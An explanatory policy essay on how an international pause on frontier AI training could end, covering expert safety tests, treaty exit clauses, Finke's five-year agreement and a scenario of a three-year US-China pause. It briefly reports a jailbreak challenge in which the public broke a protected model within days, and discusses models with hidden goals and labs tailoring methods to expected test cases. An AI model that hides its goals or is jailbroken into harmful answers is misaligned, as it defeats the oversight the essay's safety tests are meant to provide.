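An expert test gives companies a reason to do safety research, but somebody has to decide what counts as passing. A council that only estimated the chance of catastrophe might weigh unemployment and rogue AI differently from the governments it served, and they might reject its answer. Narrower tests can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none got it to answer all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

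Safety tests are similarly weak in Bostrom's model. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time, so a few passes barely distinguish them. Bostrom still finds that using these imperfect tests to decide when to launch works better than fixing the date in advance.

#### What existing treaties do

Finke surveyed the exit rules of major arms control and environmental treaties and found that none defined a goal that would end the treaty once met. The rules mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave. Several weapons treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but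 many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would then have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. The plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before they had settled on limits, but the AI limits would apply from the start.

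This gives researchers an official reason to define preparation, which no earlier treaty has done. But it shares a weakness with a fixed date, because a country that wanted to restart could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

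The clause lets a rival's progress end the pause even if safety research has barely advanced. It also gives governments a reason to keep their developers ready to restart within four months. The notice period might be too long when the rival is another signatory. In Gan's main example, the agreement would last only about four months if the leader had to give four months' notice before restarting. An agreement could avoid this by letting a country restart immediately once it had proof of cheating.

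### The last year of a three-year pause

Suppose the United States and China stop large training runs for three years but allow small experiments and chip production. If chip sales stay flat and methods improve 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 11-fold by the end of the pause. Both countries know roughly how big the jump could be, and one American laboratory is deciding what to do in the final year.

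If the pause has a fixed end date, the laboratory starts building a large data centre at month 24, since the fastest gigawatt-scale projects plan on about 12 months. Over the next few months it moves engineers from products to model design, compares training methods in small runs, and finishes the design by month 33. Spending another $1 billion on alignment research would not let it restart any sooner, so it does only what the law requires and whatever might prevent an embarrassing accident. Its lobbyists tell Congress that the data centre is nearly complete and that Chinese companies are building too.

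The American government has to persuade China to renew the pause, which otherwise expires automatically. American officials see Chinese construction in satellite images and assume that Chinese developers will restart the day it ends, so they help their own companies prepare to do the same. They also hurry to write safety tests for the first new models. Some of these tests may be valuable, but the pause will end on schedule even if they aren't ready. The fixed date does at least make cheating in the last few months nearly pointless.

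Now suppose the pause ends only when experts from both countries agree that developers can detect a model's hidden goals. If restarting is worth $300 million a month to the laboratory, spending $1 billion on research that brings approval forward by six months would earn it $1.8 billion. The laboratory puts some of its best people on the problem and trains small models with hidden goals for them to find. It also studies the experts' past decisions and tailors its methods to the test cases they are likely to use. It still builds the data centre, because the chips can serve customers during the pause.

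If one approval ends the pause for every company, each would prefer its competitors to pay for the research. The government could split the cost among them or approve companies one at a time. In the final year it also pays independent researchers to build test models that no company has seen, and argues with China about how closely each country's experts may examine the other's systems.

At month 36 the experts decide that the methods are not good enough. The government now has to defend a pause with no end date to companies with finished data centres and to voters who were told to expect three years. If the agreement includes Finke's withdrawal clause and intelligence agencies report that another country is catching up, the government can give notice and restart four months later. The laboratory would then use the same data centre and design as it would have under the fixed date, with somewhat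 better methods for finding hidden goals.
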